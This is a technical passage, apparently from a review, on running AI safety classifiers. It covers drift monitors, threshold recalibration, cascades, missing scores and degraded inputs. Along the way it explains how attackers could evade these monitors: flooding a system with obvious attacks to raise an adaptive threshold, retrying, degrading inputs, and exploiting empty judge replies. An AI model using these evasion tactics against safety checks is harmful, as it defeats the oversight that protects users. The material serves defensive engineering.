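When no threshold gives acceptable error rates in a language, translating the input may help. With thresholds fitted to the same 5% error rate, the models Yao and colleagues tested decided 17 to 19 percentage points more requests automatically in English than in the average other language. Translating every request into English first narrowed the gap to 7–14 points, though for OpenAI's model the gain in the other languages was too small to distinguish from chance. Translation may help safety classifiers less, because it can lose some of the wording that makes a message harmful.

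## Detecting drift and updating thresholds during operation

A threshold that meets its target at launch can fail to meet it a month later because the users, the input channels or the underlying model have changed. Reviewing flagged inputs reveals false alarms but not missed attacks, which are among the inputs that passed. If one input in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 10% of those, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 passed inputs to find one missed attack, on average. Operators therefore also monitor signals that need no labels, such as the classifier's scores.

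### Comparing recent scores with old ones

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that compares a classifier's recent scores with its earliest ones. The monitor stores the scores of the first 100 or 200 inputs as a fixed reference and keeps a sliding window of the same number of recent scores. After each new input, it computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two sets in the share of scores at or below any given value. For example, if 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, and the difference is smaller at every other value, the statistic is 0.30.

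Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of benign prompts, recorded the highest statistic in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. Using the highest value in each stream accounts for the hundreds of chances the monitor has to raise a false alarm, since it makes a new comparison after every input.

Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from a different collection, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or prompts in Singlish. A test counted as a success if the alarm came after the change and a matching benign stream caused no alarm. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of tests, with an average delay of about 40 inputs for the 100-score window. It never missed a change, so all the failures were false alarms. With paraphrased prompts, the delay averaged 28 inputs for DeBERTa, a small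 text classifier, and 86 for Google's guard model ShieldGemma.

These results measure how well the monitor detects changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. The streams switched from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones, which would change even a perfect classifier's scores. In one condition, the test software cut long texts to their first 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless text from two thirds of them. The monitor still raised alarms, after 25 to 47 inputs on average.

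Ordinary variety in benign traffic can also set off the monitor. When Leong replaced the uniform benign stream with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

The monitor can also miss changes that matter for a strict threshold. In the earlier example of clean and degraded inputs, suppose the share of degraded inputs rises from zero to 40%. The FPR triples, but the largest gap between the old and new benign distributions is only 0.12. Two random samples of 100 scores from the same source differ by about that much on average, and the alarm level in one of Leong's DeBERTa tests was higher, at 0.29. If every input were degraded, the gap would be 0.31, so an operator could detect a fault in a speech recogniser sooner by monitoring transcripts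 separately from typed text.

### Reweighting the calibration set

After an alarm, the operator may be able to adapt the old calibration set to the new traffic. Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration example by how common such inputs are now, divided by how common they were before. If 10% of the benign calibration inputs were degraded and 40% of current benign inputs are, each degraded example gets a weight of 4 and each clean one 0.67. In the Gaussian example, this raises the threshold for a 1% FPR from 2.50 to 2.82.

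With real text, the operator has to estimate the weights. Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish old inputs from new ones by their embeddings, used the model's odds as weights, and limited them to between 0.1 and 10. The system used the weighted calibration scores to decide which labels were plausible for each input, with a target of including the correct label 90% of the time. It abstained if both labels or neither were plausible.

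For three of the four classifiers, every calibration example received the minimum weight of 0.1. The embeddings contained 768 to 4,096 numbers, but there were only a few hundred examples, so the regression could separate old from new perfectly, which made every calibration example look completely unlike the new traffic. Because the weights were all equal, the adjustment did almost nothing. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard 3 included the correct label 17.5% of the time before the adjustment and 19% after it.

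The collapse was easy to miss because the effective sample size, a standard diagnostic, was at its maximum of 300. A high value normally means that no small group of examples dominates, but here it meant that all the weights were the same. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers fixed the problem on a collection of real jailbreaks, where Llama Guard 3's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. However, Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, so it could have gained coverage by treating both labels as plausible more often.

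Reweighting also requires the old data to contain examples like the new ones. If the calibration set has no transcripts, reweighting cannot be used to estimate how the classifier scores them.

### Monitoring whether verdicts are correct

Another approach is to monitor predictions of the classifier's mistakes, such as those made by the correctness models described earlier. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) compare the average predicted correctness on new data with the average on a labelled test set. They caution that the predictions may not be calibrated on the new data.

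Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use such predictions to decide when to collect labels and repair the system. Their method has five steps:

1. The system separates the classifier's "safe" verdicts from its "unsafe" ones. A "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing harm, and an "unsafe" one only by blocking something harmless.
2. A separate probe for each verdict reads the classifier's internal state and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct under the operator's policy. If the probability is below 50%, the system reverses the verdict.
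3. For each verdict, the monitor tracks how often the estimate falls below 0.5 and below 0.95. It raises an alarm if either becomes unusually frequent.
4. After an alarm, reviewers label 300 fresh inputs, and the operator uses them to refit the probes.
5. The operator tests the new probes on another 300 labelled inputs. They pass if the detection rate is at most five percentage points below its earlier level and the share of safe inputs blocked is at most five points above. If they fail, the operator can repeat the audit up to three times before retraining the classifier itself.

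The alarm uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds evidence from one input to the next:

new sum = max(0, old sum + evidence from the latest input)

Suppose low correctness estimates normally occur 5% of the time, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 10%. Each low estimate adds log(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, to a running sum, and any other estimate subtracts 0.054. At the normal rate, the sum tends to fall back to zero. At 10%, it grows by about 0.02 per input on average, so it would reach an alarm level of 5 after roughly 240 inputs.

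CUSUM suits weak changes that last. In a simulation by Leong, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of inputs had changed. CUSUM reached the same detection rate when only 4% had changed, but it took about 930 inputs to detect the change. CUSUM may be less dependable on mixed traffic, where it raised false alarms in every stream in one run but hardly any more than before in another run of the same experiment.

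Sandoval and Topcu tested their monitor with Llama Guard 3 and ten simulated attack campaigns, each using a category of harm left out of the probes' training data. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary inputs, and the campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. They ran each campaign ten times, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median attack share of 11.5%. By then, about 420 inputs from the campaign had arrived. A real campaign that stayed at 1% of traffic might never set off the alarm.

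A Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%. It had no false alarms in 90 tests on ordinary traffic, compared with 14 for the new monitor. The main advantage of the more complex system is therefore that it can be repaired by refitting its probes, which a score monitor doesn't have.

In a separate test of 100 episodes, the refitted probes passed within the label budget in 79, 64 of them after the first audit. The median number of labels used was 600. But passing did not always mean the system had improved. The detection rate rose in 44 of those 79 episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, with a median gain of 1.4 points. Some of the old probes were probably already good enough to pass.

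Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of campaigns, adding each repaired campaign to the monitor's reference for normal traffic. In two of the sequences, a later campaign raised no alarm. By then, campaign material made up more than 40% of the reference. An operator who keeps updating the reference can thus make the monitor less sensitive to the traffic it is supposed to detect.

The method also requires access to the classifier's internal state. Probes given only the score caught a much smaller share of the harmful content the classifier had missed.

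### Updating the threshold after each input

An online rule changes the threshold a little after every input instead of waiting for an alarm. For a target FPR of α, the rule is

new threshold = old threshold + η(flag − α)

where flag is 1 if the classifier flagged a benign input and 0 if it passed one, and η sets the step size. With a 1% target and η = 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each benign input that passes lowers it by 0.0005. The two movements balance when one benign input in 100 is flagged.

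This is a simplified form of adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their version adjusts the target error level and sets the threshold at the corresponding quantile of earlier scores, as in the conformal method described above.

The rule controls the long-run FPR without assuming that the traffic is stable. Adding up the changes over *T* benign inputs gives

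average FPR − α = (final threshold − first threshold) / (η*T*)

If the threshold moves by no more than 2 over 100,000 benign inputs, the average FPR is within 0.04 percentage points of the target. As with the conformal threshold, this bound does not cover the detection rate, and the FPR can still be too high on one day and too low on another.

The step size determines how quickly the threshold adapts. If all benign scores in the Gaussian example rise by 0.8, a threshold with a step size of 0.05 takes roughly 1,000 benign inputs to get within 0.1 of its new value, and random variation then keeps moving it by about 0.1. With a step size ten times as large, the threshold would adapt about ten times as fast, but its random movements would be about three times as large. A follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), presents a method that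 does not require the size of the shift in advance and adapts when that size changes.

### When attacks raise the threshold

The online rule requires inputs known to be benign. An operator without labels might apply it to all traffic, reasoning that nearly every input is benign. The rule would then hold the total share of flagged inputs at 1%, so a rise in attacks would push the threshold up.

Suppose attacks rise to 5% of traffic in the Gaussian example and all inputs are clean. At the original threshold of 2.33, the classifier flags 4.7% of inputs. The rule treats the extra flags as false alarms and raises the threshold until the classifier flags 1% of inputs again.

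| | Threshold fixed at 2.33 | Total flags held at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.33 | 3.85 |
| Share of traffic flagged | 4.7% | 1% |
| FPR | 1% | 0.006% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 20% |
| Attacks missed per million inputs | 12,500 | 40,000 |

The flag rate looks perfectly stable throughout. An attacker could also cause this deliberately by sending many obvious attacks before the one that matters.

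Reviewing the flagged inputs largely solves the problem. The operator leaves confirmed attacks out of the update and treats every unflagged input as benign. A few of those will be missed attacks, but in this example they would raise the long-run FPR only from 1% to 1.01%. If there are too many flagged inputs to review, reviewers can check a random sample and give each confirmed false alarm proportionally more weight.

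It would also be sensible to limit how far the threshold can move without human approval and to test each proposed threshold on stored attacks. In the example, the test would show the fall in detection if the stored attacks resembled current ones.

### Refreshing a threshold on genuine traffic

*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), a study of ships' radio signals, shows how well a periodic update can work when the operator has genuine examples. Ships broadcast their identity through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but any transmitter can claim any identity. The study's detector recognises small imperfections in each ship's transmitter and raises an alarm when the hardware is unfamiliar.

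The team set the detector's threshold for 5% false alarms using signals from the ships' registration period. At least ten days later, the same threshold gave 20.9% false alarms. The detector still ranked unfamiliar transmitters well above registered ones, with an AUROC of 0.956, so the main problem was a shift in the scores. The team set a new threshold using the first quarter of the registered ships' later signals, which took 4.7 hours to collect. On the remaining signals, false alarms fell to 5.3% and the detector caught 88.8% of unfamiliar transmitters.

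False alarm rates varied from 3.0% to 9.2% between training runs. Basing the threshold on only the first tenth of the signals kept false alarms to 2.2% but reduced detection to 71.4%.

The drift began almost immediately. The average evidence that a registered ship's signal was unfamiliar was 1.00 in a random test split, 1.48 for signals at least half an hour newer than the training data, and 1.61 after ten days. The random split was too easy a test because 91% of its signals came within a minute of a training signal from the same ship. A safety team that tests only on a random sample of last month's traffic could make the same mistake, so it should also test on later traffic.

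The method depends on the refresh signals being genuine. An unregistered transmitter that used a registered ship's identity during those 4.7 hours would raise the threshold. The problem is harder for a chatbot operator, who has no list of registered users whose requests are known to be harmless.

### Choosing the threshold again or retraining

In Brom and Li's drift experiment, reselecting the threshold at regular intervals worked better than adjusting it in small steps or retraining. They used Laya again, with the same 95% target for automatic decisions. Each stream contained 9,000 commands, and the change began between the 3,000th and the 5,000th. Labels came from the commands that Laya sent to a person and from a random 5% of those it decided automatically.

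One change introduced subjects that Laya had not seen in training. Another swapped the correct labels of two pairs of intents, much as a new policy might. In a separate test, typing noise rose and fell in a regular cycle. The table shows the share of 500-command windows in which accuracy was below 95%. For the new subjects and swapped labels, it counts only windows after the change. A dash means the comparison did not include that method.

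| Method | New subjects | Swapped labels | Typing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 94% | 96% | – |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 94% | 95% | – |
| Retraining every 3,000 commands | 83% | 62% | 44% |
| Re-estimating accuracy at each confidence level | 57% | 38% | 51% |
| Choosing the threshold again in every window | 37% | 21% | 1% |

Adaptive conformal inference barely improved on a fixed threshold, even though the team had tuned it on separate streams. Resetting the threshold in every window with the cautious Learn then Test rule did best in all three tests. It also had the lowest total penalty when a wrong automatic action counted ten times as much as a human review.

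However, it required many more labels: 302 per 1,000 commands with new subjects and 572 with swapped labels. The team's own system, which retrained when it detected a loss of accuracy, used 110 and 133 respectively, but its accuracy was too low in 86% and 93% of windows. It checked only about 25 automatic decisions per window, and with new subjects it typically did not retrain until about 1,900 commands after the change.

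Laya's accuracy hardly changed when the stream switched from Portuguese to English, so updates were unnecessary. The team's system avoided retraining there and had the lowest average cost, though two of the threshold-only methods had about the same cost. An operator would therefore benefit from checking whether errors have increased before making an update.

### When the underlying model changes

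A probe reads the main model's activations, so updating that model can change the probe's scores even if the inputs stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect by keeping the prompts, probe and threshold fixed while they replaced the model. They made 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates, with a target false positive rate of 1%.

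The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a check based on ranking would not have detected these shifts.

Recalibrating the threshold on stored benign prompts returned the average FPR to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first nine comparisons. Stored prompts work here because the model has changed but the users have not. They would not help with a new speech recogniser, because they don't contain its errors.

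Shire and Kim also tested a warning that estimates the new FPR from the average and spread of the stored prompts' scores. In a wider set of tests across different model layers, it flagged 91.8% of the updates that at least doubled or halved the FPR, and correctly left 89.8% of the others unflagged. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores flagged more of the updates that changed the FPR this much, but left only 54.3% of the others unflagged, because many changes in the scores hardly affect the share above the threshold.

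Some model updates also damage a classifier's ranking of inputs, which AUROC measures. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of probe on two models. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of tests. After fine-tuning, it fell by at least that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Across all updates, probes that detect harmful requests had a median AUROC loss of 0.024, but their median detection rate at a 1% FPR fell by ten percentage points.

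Duan repaired the damaged probes without labels by running the same texts through the old and new models and learning to convert the new activations into the old ones. Judged by AUROC, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. However, Shire and Kim found that one version of this conversion left the false positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests, and another did so in 13. Operators should therefore recalibrate the threshold after using the conversion.

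In a simulation reported in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added small disturbances to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier reads. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to about 0.50, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. They conclude that developers should retrain such classifiers after every model update, but acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The disturbances may also be larger than they sound, because under the paper's formula for random noise, a level of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 60% of the embedding's length.

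Real updates often leave a probe usable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can carry over from a base model to versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning. But Shire and Kim report that when the threshold stayed the same, the transferred probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Retraining the probe after every update may be unnecessary, but the operator should always run stored benign prompts and known attacks through the new model, using the benign prompts to set the new threshold and the attacks to check whether detection at that threshold is still acceptable.

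## Inputs too poor to judge, by accident or by design

Some inputs contain too little evidence for any threshold to work well. For degraded inputs in the Gaussian example, the operator could have 18% detection with a 1% FPR, or 75% detection with a 23% FPR. An operator who can accept neither has to do something other than move the threshold.

### Five responses and their costs

| Response | Main cost | How it can fail |
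|---|---|---|
| Ask the user to repeat the input | Delay | Gives an attacker another try |
| Clean or translate the input and score it again | An extra model call | Changes or drops the part that matters |
| Escalate to a stronger classifier or a person | Computing or staff time | The reviewer cannot read the input either |
| Answer with a weaker model | Worse answers for innocent users | The weaker model may still give harmful help |
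| Block | Innocent users get no answer | Refuses some groups of users far more often than others |

Asking for a repeat works best for speech and photographs, because a new capture can restore lost detail, as at a passport gate. It does not work when an AI agent reads a garbled web page, because the user did not write the page and its author may be the attacker. Retries also weaken detection. If a classifier catches 75% of independent attempts, an attacker with three tries has a 58% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are correlated, so ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) requires testers to measure error rates over whole transactions, including every attempt the policy allows.

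Cleaning an input can remove the evidence of harm. Leong asked a language model to rephrase 20 harmful prompts, and the model refused eight. GPT-5.1, acting as a safety judge, gave a score of at least 0.5 to 19 of the 20 originals and 11 of the 12 rephrased prompts. With the eight refusals counted as rephrased prompts, only 11 of 20 reached 0.5, because the text of a refusal is harmless. A system that cleans inputs should therefore treat a failed rewrite as an error and not score it as the user's request. It should also send the main model the same version that the classifier scored. Otherwise the classifier may approve the cleaned text while the main model answers the original.

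Translating inputs into English has a similar risk but a larger possible gain. In another of Leong's tests, GPT-4o-mini flagged 41 of 49 attacks in English but only 31 of the same 49 in Spanish.

Anthropic uses a weaker model to answer some requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag. This spares innocent users a refusal, but the benefit depends on how well the system picks out risky requests. *False Floors* (2026) tested 96 cascades that sent requests with high predicted risk to a fixed safer model and the rest to a cheap one. In one setting, only 16 produced less harm on new data than a simple mixture of models planned for the same budget. The improvement was at most 0.47 percentage points, and six of the 16 cost more than the mixture.

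### Why one cascade escalated 8% of inputs and another 92%

Escalation has produced both good and bad results. The best version of the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini sent about 8% of inputs from the probe to a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper version still beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost.

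A cascade can beat both of its parts if they make different mistakes, as these two did.

| Attacks | Missed by the probe | Missed by Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations with several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Sending Flash more than the optimal number of inputs raised the error again, probably because Flash then overrode confident decisions that the probe had got right. The error bars are wide and overlap for most versions of the cascade, so its lead over Flash alone is uncertain. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* reports a similar saving with guard models. A cascade from a model with 2 billion parameters to one with 8 billion came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy and cost 55% less to run.

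In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result for prompt injection. They used three small classifiers as gates and sent uncertain inputs to GPT-5.5 for a final decision. They measured how many inputs each gate had to escalate for the system to miss at most 1% of attacks.

| Gate | Attacks missed by the gate alone, threshold 0.5 | Inputs escalated | FPR of the whole system |
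|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 93.2% | 91.9% | 40.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 90.8% | 92.5% | 43.7% |
| Jev | 64.9% | 92.6% | 45.8% |

Much of the escalation happened because 41,981 of the 47,611 test inputs, or 88%, were attacks. To miss at most 1% of them, a system can let only 419 through. The larger Prompt Guard model scored 39,119 attacks below 0.5, so at least 38,700 of those, or 81% of all test inputs, had to go to the reviewer. If one input in 10,000 were an attack and the model scored the same share of attacks below 0.5, those attacks would be less than 0.01% of traffic.

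But the gates also escalated many benign inputs. Even if every attack in the test went to the reviewer, the published rates imply that at least 31% of the benign inputs did too, and at least 37% with Jev as the gate. Nearly all the benign inputs came from PIDS-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so the gates would probably escalate a smaller share of benign inputs in ordinary traffic.

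The high false positive rate has more to do with the reviewer's threshold, which Lan and colleagues set at 0.0527 to avoid missed attacks. On the data they used to choose it, the reviewer caught every attack but also flagged 98.6% of benign inputs, so sending it a benign input was almost the same as blocking that input. With a threshold of 0.5, the reviewer flagged only 13.0% of benign inputs in the main test, but it missed 17.1% of attacks, so escalating nearly everything to it could not have brought misses down to 1%.

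The error rates of any cascade follow from the same sums:

system FNR = share of harmful inputs the gate passes + share it escalates × reviewer's FNR

system FPR = share of benign inputs the gate blocks + share it escalates × reviewer's FPR

The reviewer's error rates here are for the inputs it receives, which are usually harder than average. Escalation therefore helps only if those rates are acceptable on the inputs that the gate cannot judge.

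The two teams also had different aims. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error that tolerates a fair number of missed attacks, while Lan and colleagues allowed no more than 1% to be missed. Meeting the stricter target takes far more escalation when the gate confidently passes attacks. Attacks that the larger Prompt Guard model missed had an average score of 0.011, so they looked less uncertain than many benign inputs. With escalation, the average decision took 3.7 to 3.9 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for either Prompt Guard model alone.

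In an illustration, Lan and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a missed attack and 0.5 to a review. Their systems then average a penalty of 1.35 to 1.39 per input. Blocking every input would have averaged only 0.12, because 12% of the inputs were benign. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, passing everything would average 0.01, and reviewing everything would average at least 0.5. The team warns against applying its figures to real systems. An operator comparing cascades has to redo the calculation with the proportion of attacks in its own traffic.

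Neither team isolated the effect of poor input quality on escalation, but two studies of images examined it. In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026), a small model given degraded photographs became uncertain and escalated nearly every case to a larger model. This avoided errors but removed the savings that justified the cascade. Escalation was safe only because the larger model received clean photographs, whereas a second text classifier would read the same bad transcript as the first.

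Routing can also fail in the other direction, with too few cases escalated. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested methods that learn which images of the back of the eye to refer to a doctor. On corrupted images, lowering the penalty for referral sometimes caused one method to refer fewer cases. An operator should therefore measure both how many degraded inputs the system escalates and how accurately it classifies them.

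### When the classifier returns no score

A classifier may also return no usable score, for example because the input is too long, the request times out, or the reply doesn't contain a number. Biometric testers would call this a failure to acquire. Software that expects a score may substitute a default value, and the operator may never notice.

Leong found this problem while testing general-purpose models as safety judges with a limit of 16 tokens per reply. Twelve of 31 models appeared to score every input at about 1.0, even harmless ones. Several were reasoning models, which use tokens on hidden reasoning before they answer. They had reached the limit and returned empty replies, which the test software recorded as 1.0. Leong had first suspected a side effect of their training.

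In a follow-up with 100 prompts, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores when limited to 16 tokens. With 500 tokens, they returned 99 or 100 valid scores each and separated harmful from benign prompts perfectly. Leong's default value caused false alarms, but if the software had treated empty replies as "safe", it would have let every attack through.

The failures are especially dangerous at token limits where only some replies are empty. For o3, half of the replies to simple benign questions were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful requests followed by an optimised string of characters needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate. At 80 tokens, only about 13% of these harmful requests got a score, while the fitted curve for benign questions gives 99.7%. For a million requests that include 100 attacks, those rates give the following counts.

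| | Total | With a score | Without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 999,900 | about 997,100 | about 2,800 |
| Attacks | 100 | 13 | 87 |

Only 0.3% of all requests have no score, but they include 87 of the 100 attacks. An operator who dismissed them as a minor technical fault and let them pass would detect at most 13% of attacks. Blocking them would catch at least 87% of attacks and add less than 0.3 percentage points to the FPR. Real traffic would probably show a smaller difference, because Leong's harmful prompts differed from the benign ones in length and form as well as in content.

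Blocking every unscored input can mean refusing most benign ones. In Leong's tests, GPT-5-nano returned no score for 19 of 20 benign prompts. Raising the token limit does not always produce a score. With a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini still gave no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts. An operator has to measure the share of missing scores separately for benign and harmful inputs before deciding how to handle unscored inputs.

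The biometric testing standard offers a way to count them. ISO/IEC requires testers to record every attempt, including failures to acquire. Testers leave the failures out of the false match and false non-match rates, which describe completed comparisons, but include them in the rates for the whole system. At a door, a failure keeps the door shut, so failures reduce false acceptances:

false accept rate = FMR × (1 − failure rate)

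A chatbot that passes unscored inputs misses any harmful ones among them. If *D* is the detection rate on scored inputs and *m* is the share of harmful inputs with no score, the system's overall detection rate is *D*(1 − *m*). With *D* at 90% and *m* at 87%, the overall rate is about 12%, but a report that covers only scored inputs would still show 90%.

A sensible system would store a missing score as its own outcome, with the reason if known. It could then retry the call with a higher limit and, if that also failed, send the input to a different classifier. The operator should also set an alarm on the share of missing scores for each language, length range and input channel, because a monitor that compares only valid scores would not detect a change in that share.

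### When senders choose the quality

If poor quality is always an accident, letting an unreadable input through can be reasonable. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. A missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and an expert review costs 1. If the expert is always right, the lowest expected cost comes from doing nothing when the probability of a warm day is below 1%, raising the alarm when it is above 67%, and asking the expert in between.

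Suppose the costs are the same, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a safety classifier cannot read an input at all. The probability that the input is harmful stays at one in 10,000, so passing it has an expected cost of 0.01, a hundredth of the cost of a review. The same logic applies when the likelihood-ratio rule requires a higher score for degraded inputs. Unlike rivers, however, some people who send harmful requests try to avoid detection.

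As with languages, a determined attacker can keep using the kind of input the system catches least often, so the lowest detection rate matters most. The table compares rules for the Gaussian example, with 10% of benign traffic degraded.

| Rule | Detection, clean | Detection, degraded | Overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood ratio above 2.48 | 75% | 14% | 1.0% |
| FPR of 1% in each band | 75% | 18% | 1.0% |
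| Same threshold of 2.33 | 75% | 45% | 1.5% |
| Equal detection, overall FPR of 1% | 51% | 51% | 1.0% |
| At least 75% detection in each band | 75% | 75% | 3.2% |

If clean and degraded inputs have the same false positive rate, the classifier has an 18% chance of detecting this attacker. To raise that to 75%, the operator has to flag 23% of benign degraded inputs. False alarms per million benign requests then rise from 10,000 to about 32,000, with 23,000 on degraded inputs and 9,000 on clean ones.

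Instead of blocking all the flagged degraded inputs, the operator can send only those inputs to another classifier. If that classifier clears 90% of the benign ones and confirms 95% of the harmful ones, the overall FPR falls to about 1.1%, while detection on degraded inputs falls only from 75% to 71%. The extra classifier has to process about 2.3% of traffic. People could not easily do this work, because 23,000 reviews at one minute each would take about 390 hours.

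An attacker who degrades a request also risks getting a useless answer, since the main model may misunderstand the request. An operator should not rely on this, because the main model is usually much larger than the classifier and may well understand a request that the classifier cannot.

### Poor fingerprints at the US border

US border officials faced the same problem with fingerprints in the early 2000s, when the US-VISIT programme compared two fingerprints from each visitor with a watchlist. *Using Fingerprint Image Quality to Improve the Identification Performance*, by Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja, treats the task as a game between the government and a terrorist group. The government first sets its matching rules, subject to a limit on the average time spent on each legal visitor. The terrorist group then chooses the print quality that gives the lowest chance of detection.

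| Rule | Predicted detection |
|---|---|
| Two fingers, same rule for all prints | 53% |
| Two fingers, rule depends on print quality | 73% |
| More than two fingers for visitors with poor prints | 95% |

The quality-dependent rule flags poor prints at lower match scores. As Wein explained in American City & County's *Fingerprinting Under Fire*, officials can offset the extra inspections by slightly raising the match score required to flag good prints. More inspectors would have helped only a little under either two-finger rule. Collecting more evidence from people whose prints were hard to read produced the largest gain.

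These are predictions from a model. In testimony published as *Disrupting Terrorist Travel* by CISAC, a Stanford security research centre, Wein told Congress that the recommendations depend on terrorist groups eventually using people with poor prints. The government later announced a move to ten fingerprints. According to CISAC's *Biometric Analysis of the US-VISIT Program*, Baveja found a way to do as well with two fingers by adding a stage that compares the prints' texture instead of their minutiae. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be a second classifier that uses different evidence, such as the original audio instead of the transcript.

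ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) uses "concealer" for someone who tries not to be recognised and "impostor" for someone who tries to be recognised as someone else. Busch (2024) associates concealers with watchlist searches. The standard counts deliberately altered fingerprints as a means of attack, but it warns that automated detection cannot infer a person's intent. A system may be unable to tell an attack from a sample that someone presented badly.

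### Innocent senders

Most people who send poor inputs have no bad intent. They may be typing in a hurry, dictating in a noisy room, photographing an old document, or writing in a dialect or a second language. Route Fifty's *Scientists say U.S. Visit can be hoodwinked* (2005) reports Wein as saying that about 5% of the public and 10% of people on the watchlist had poor fingerprints because of genetics or hard labour. If one visitor in 100,000 were on the watchlist, then by those figures only one in 50,000 visitors with poor prints would be on it.

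Even if every attacker chose low quality, innocent senders of low-quality inputs would far outnumber them. Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks, all degraded, and 100,000 benign degraded requests. The threshold that catches 75 of the attacks also flags about 23,000 innocent requests, or more than 300 for each attack caught. Low quality may justify a second check, but it is very weak grounds for blocking a request and even weaker for banning an account.

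Some poor inputs are also easier to replace than others. In *The Myth of Goats*, Hicklin, Watson and Ulery (2005) dispute the common claim that about 2% of people cannot give usable fingerprints, because a small share of hard-to-match prints does not imply an equal share of hard-to-match people. Similarly, one garbled recording does not mean the user's next one will be garbled. But someone with a strong accent or a speech impairment might have to repeat every request, so the operator should track how often each user is asked to repeat and offer an alternative, such as typing.

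The European Union's rules for Eurodac, its fingerprint and face database for asylum and irregular migration, are meant to treat accident and intent differently. If an asylum applicant's fingertips are in too poor a condition to give a usable print, officials must take the prints again. National law must provide measures against people who refuse, with coercion as a last resort. Officials may not use those measures on vulnerable people who did not intentionally cause the condition of their fingertips or face. Under the regulation, if officials cannot take usable data for reasons such as poor quality, that should not count against the person's asylum claim. These rules rely on an official who can meet the person and judge the cause, which a chatbot operator usually cannot do.

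### Should low quality ever loosen a threshold?

These considerations suggest that low quality should trigger more scrutiny and never a looser threshold, meaning one that lets through scores the system would flag in a clean input. We can test this rule with the Gaussian example. The table lists three ways degradation could change the scores.

| Change in scores | Detection if the threshold stays at 2.33 | Threshold for 75% detection | FPR at that threshold |
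|---|---|---|---|
| All rise by 0.8 | 93% | 3.13 | 1% |
| All fall by 0.8 | 45% | 1.53 | 1% |
| Class means move closer | 45% | 1.53 | 23% |

If degradation raises all scores, the rule is too strict. A threshold of 3.13 would give degraded inputs the same error rates as clean ones, so an attacker would gain nothing by degrading an input. Keeping the threshold at 2.33 gives innocent users more than six times as many false alarms. The rule is too lenient if degradation lowers all scores, because an unchanged threshold satisfies it even though detection drops to 45%. A better rule would set a minimum detection rate for every quality band, which would allow a higher threshold where that is harmless but require a lower one where detection would otherwise fall too far.

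The simple rule is still a good default for an operator who has not tested harmful inputs of that quality. Benign scores have the same distribution whether all scores rise by 0.8 or the class means move closer, so the operator cannot tell from benign traffic which has happened. Raising the threshold to 3.13 restores the 1% FPR in both cases, but detection is 75% if all scores rose and 18% if the means moved closer. Until the operator has scored enough known attacks at that quality to tell which has happened, it is safer to leave the threshold where it is and send the extra flags to a second check.
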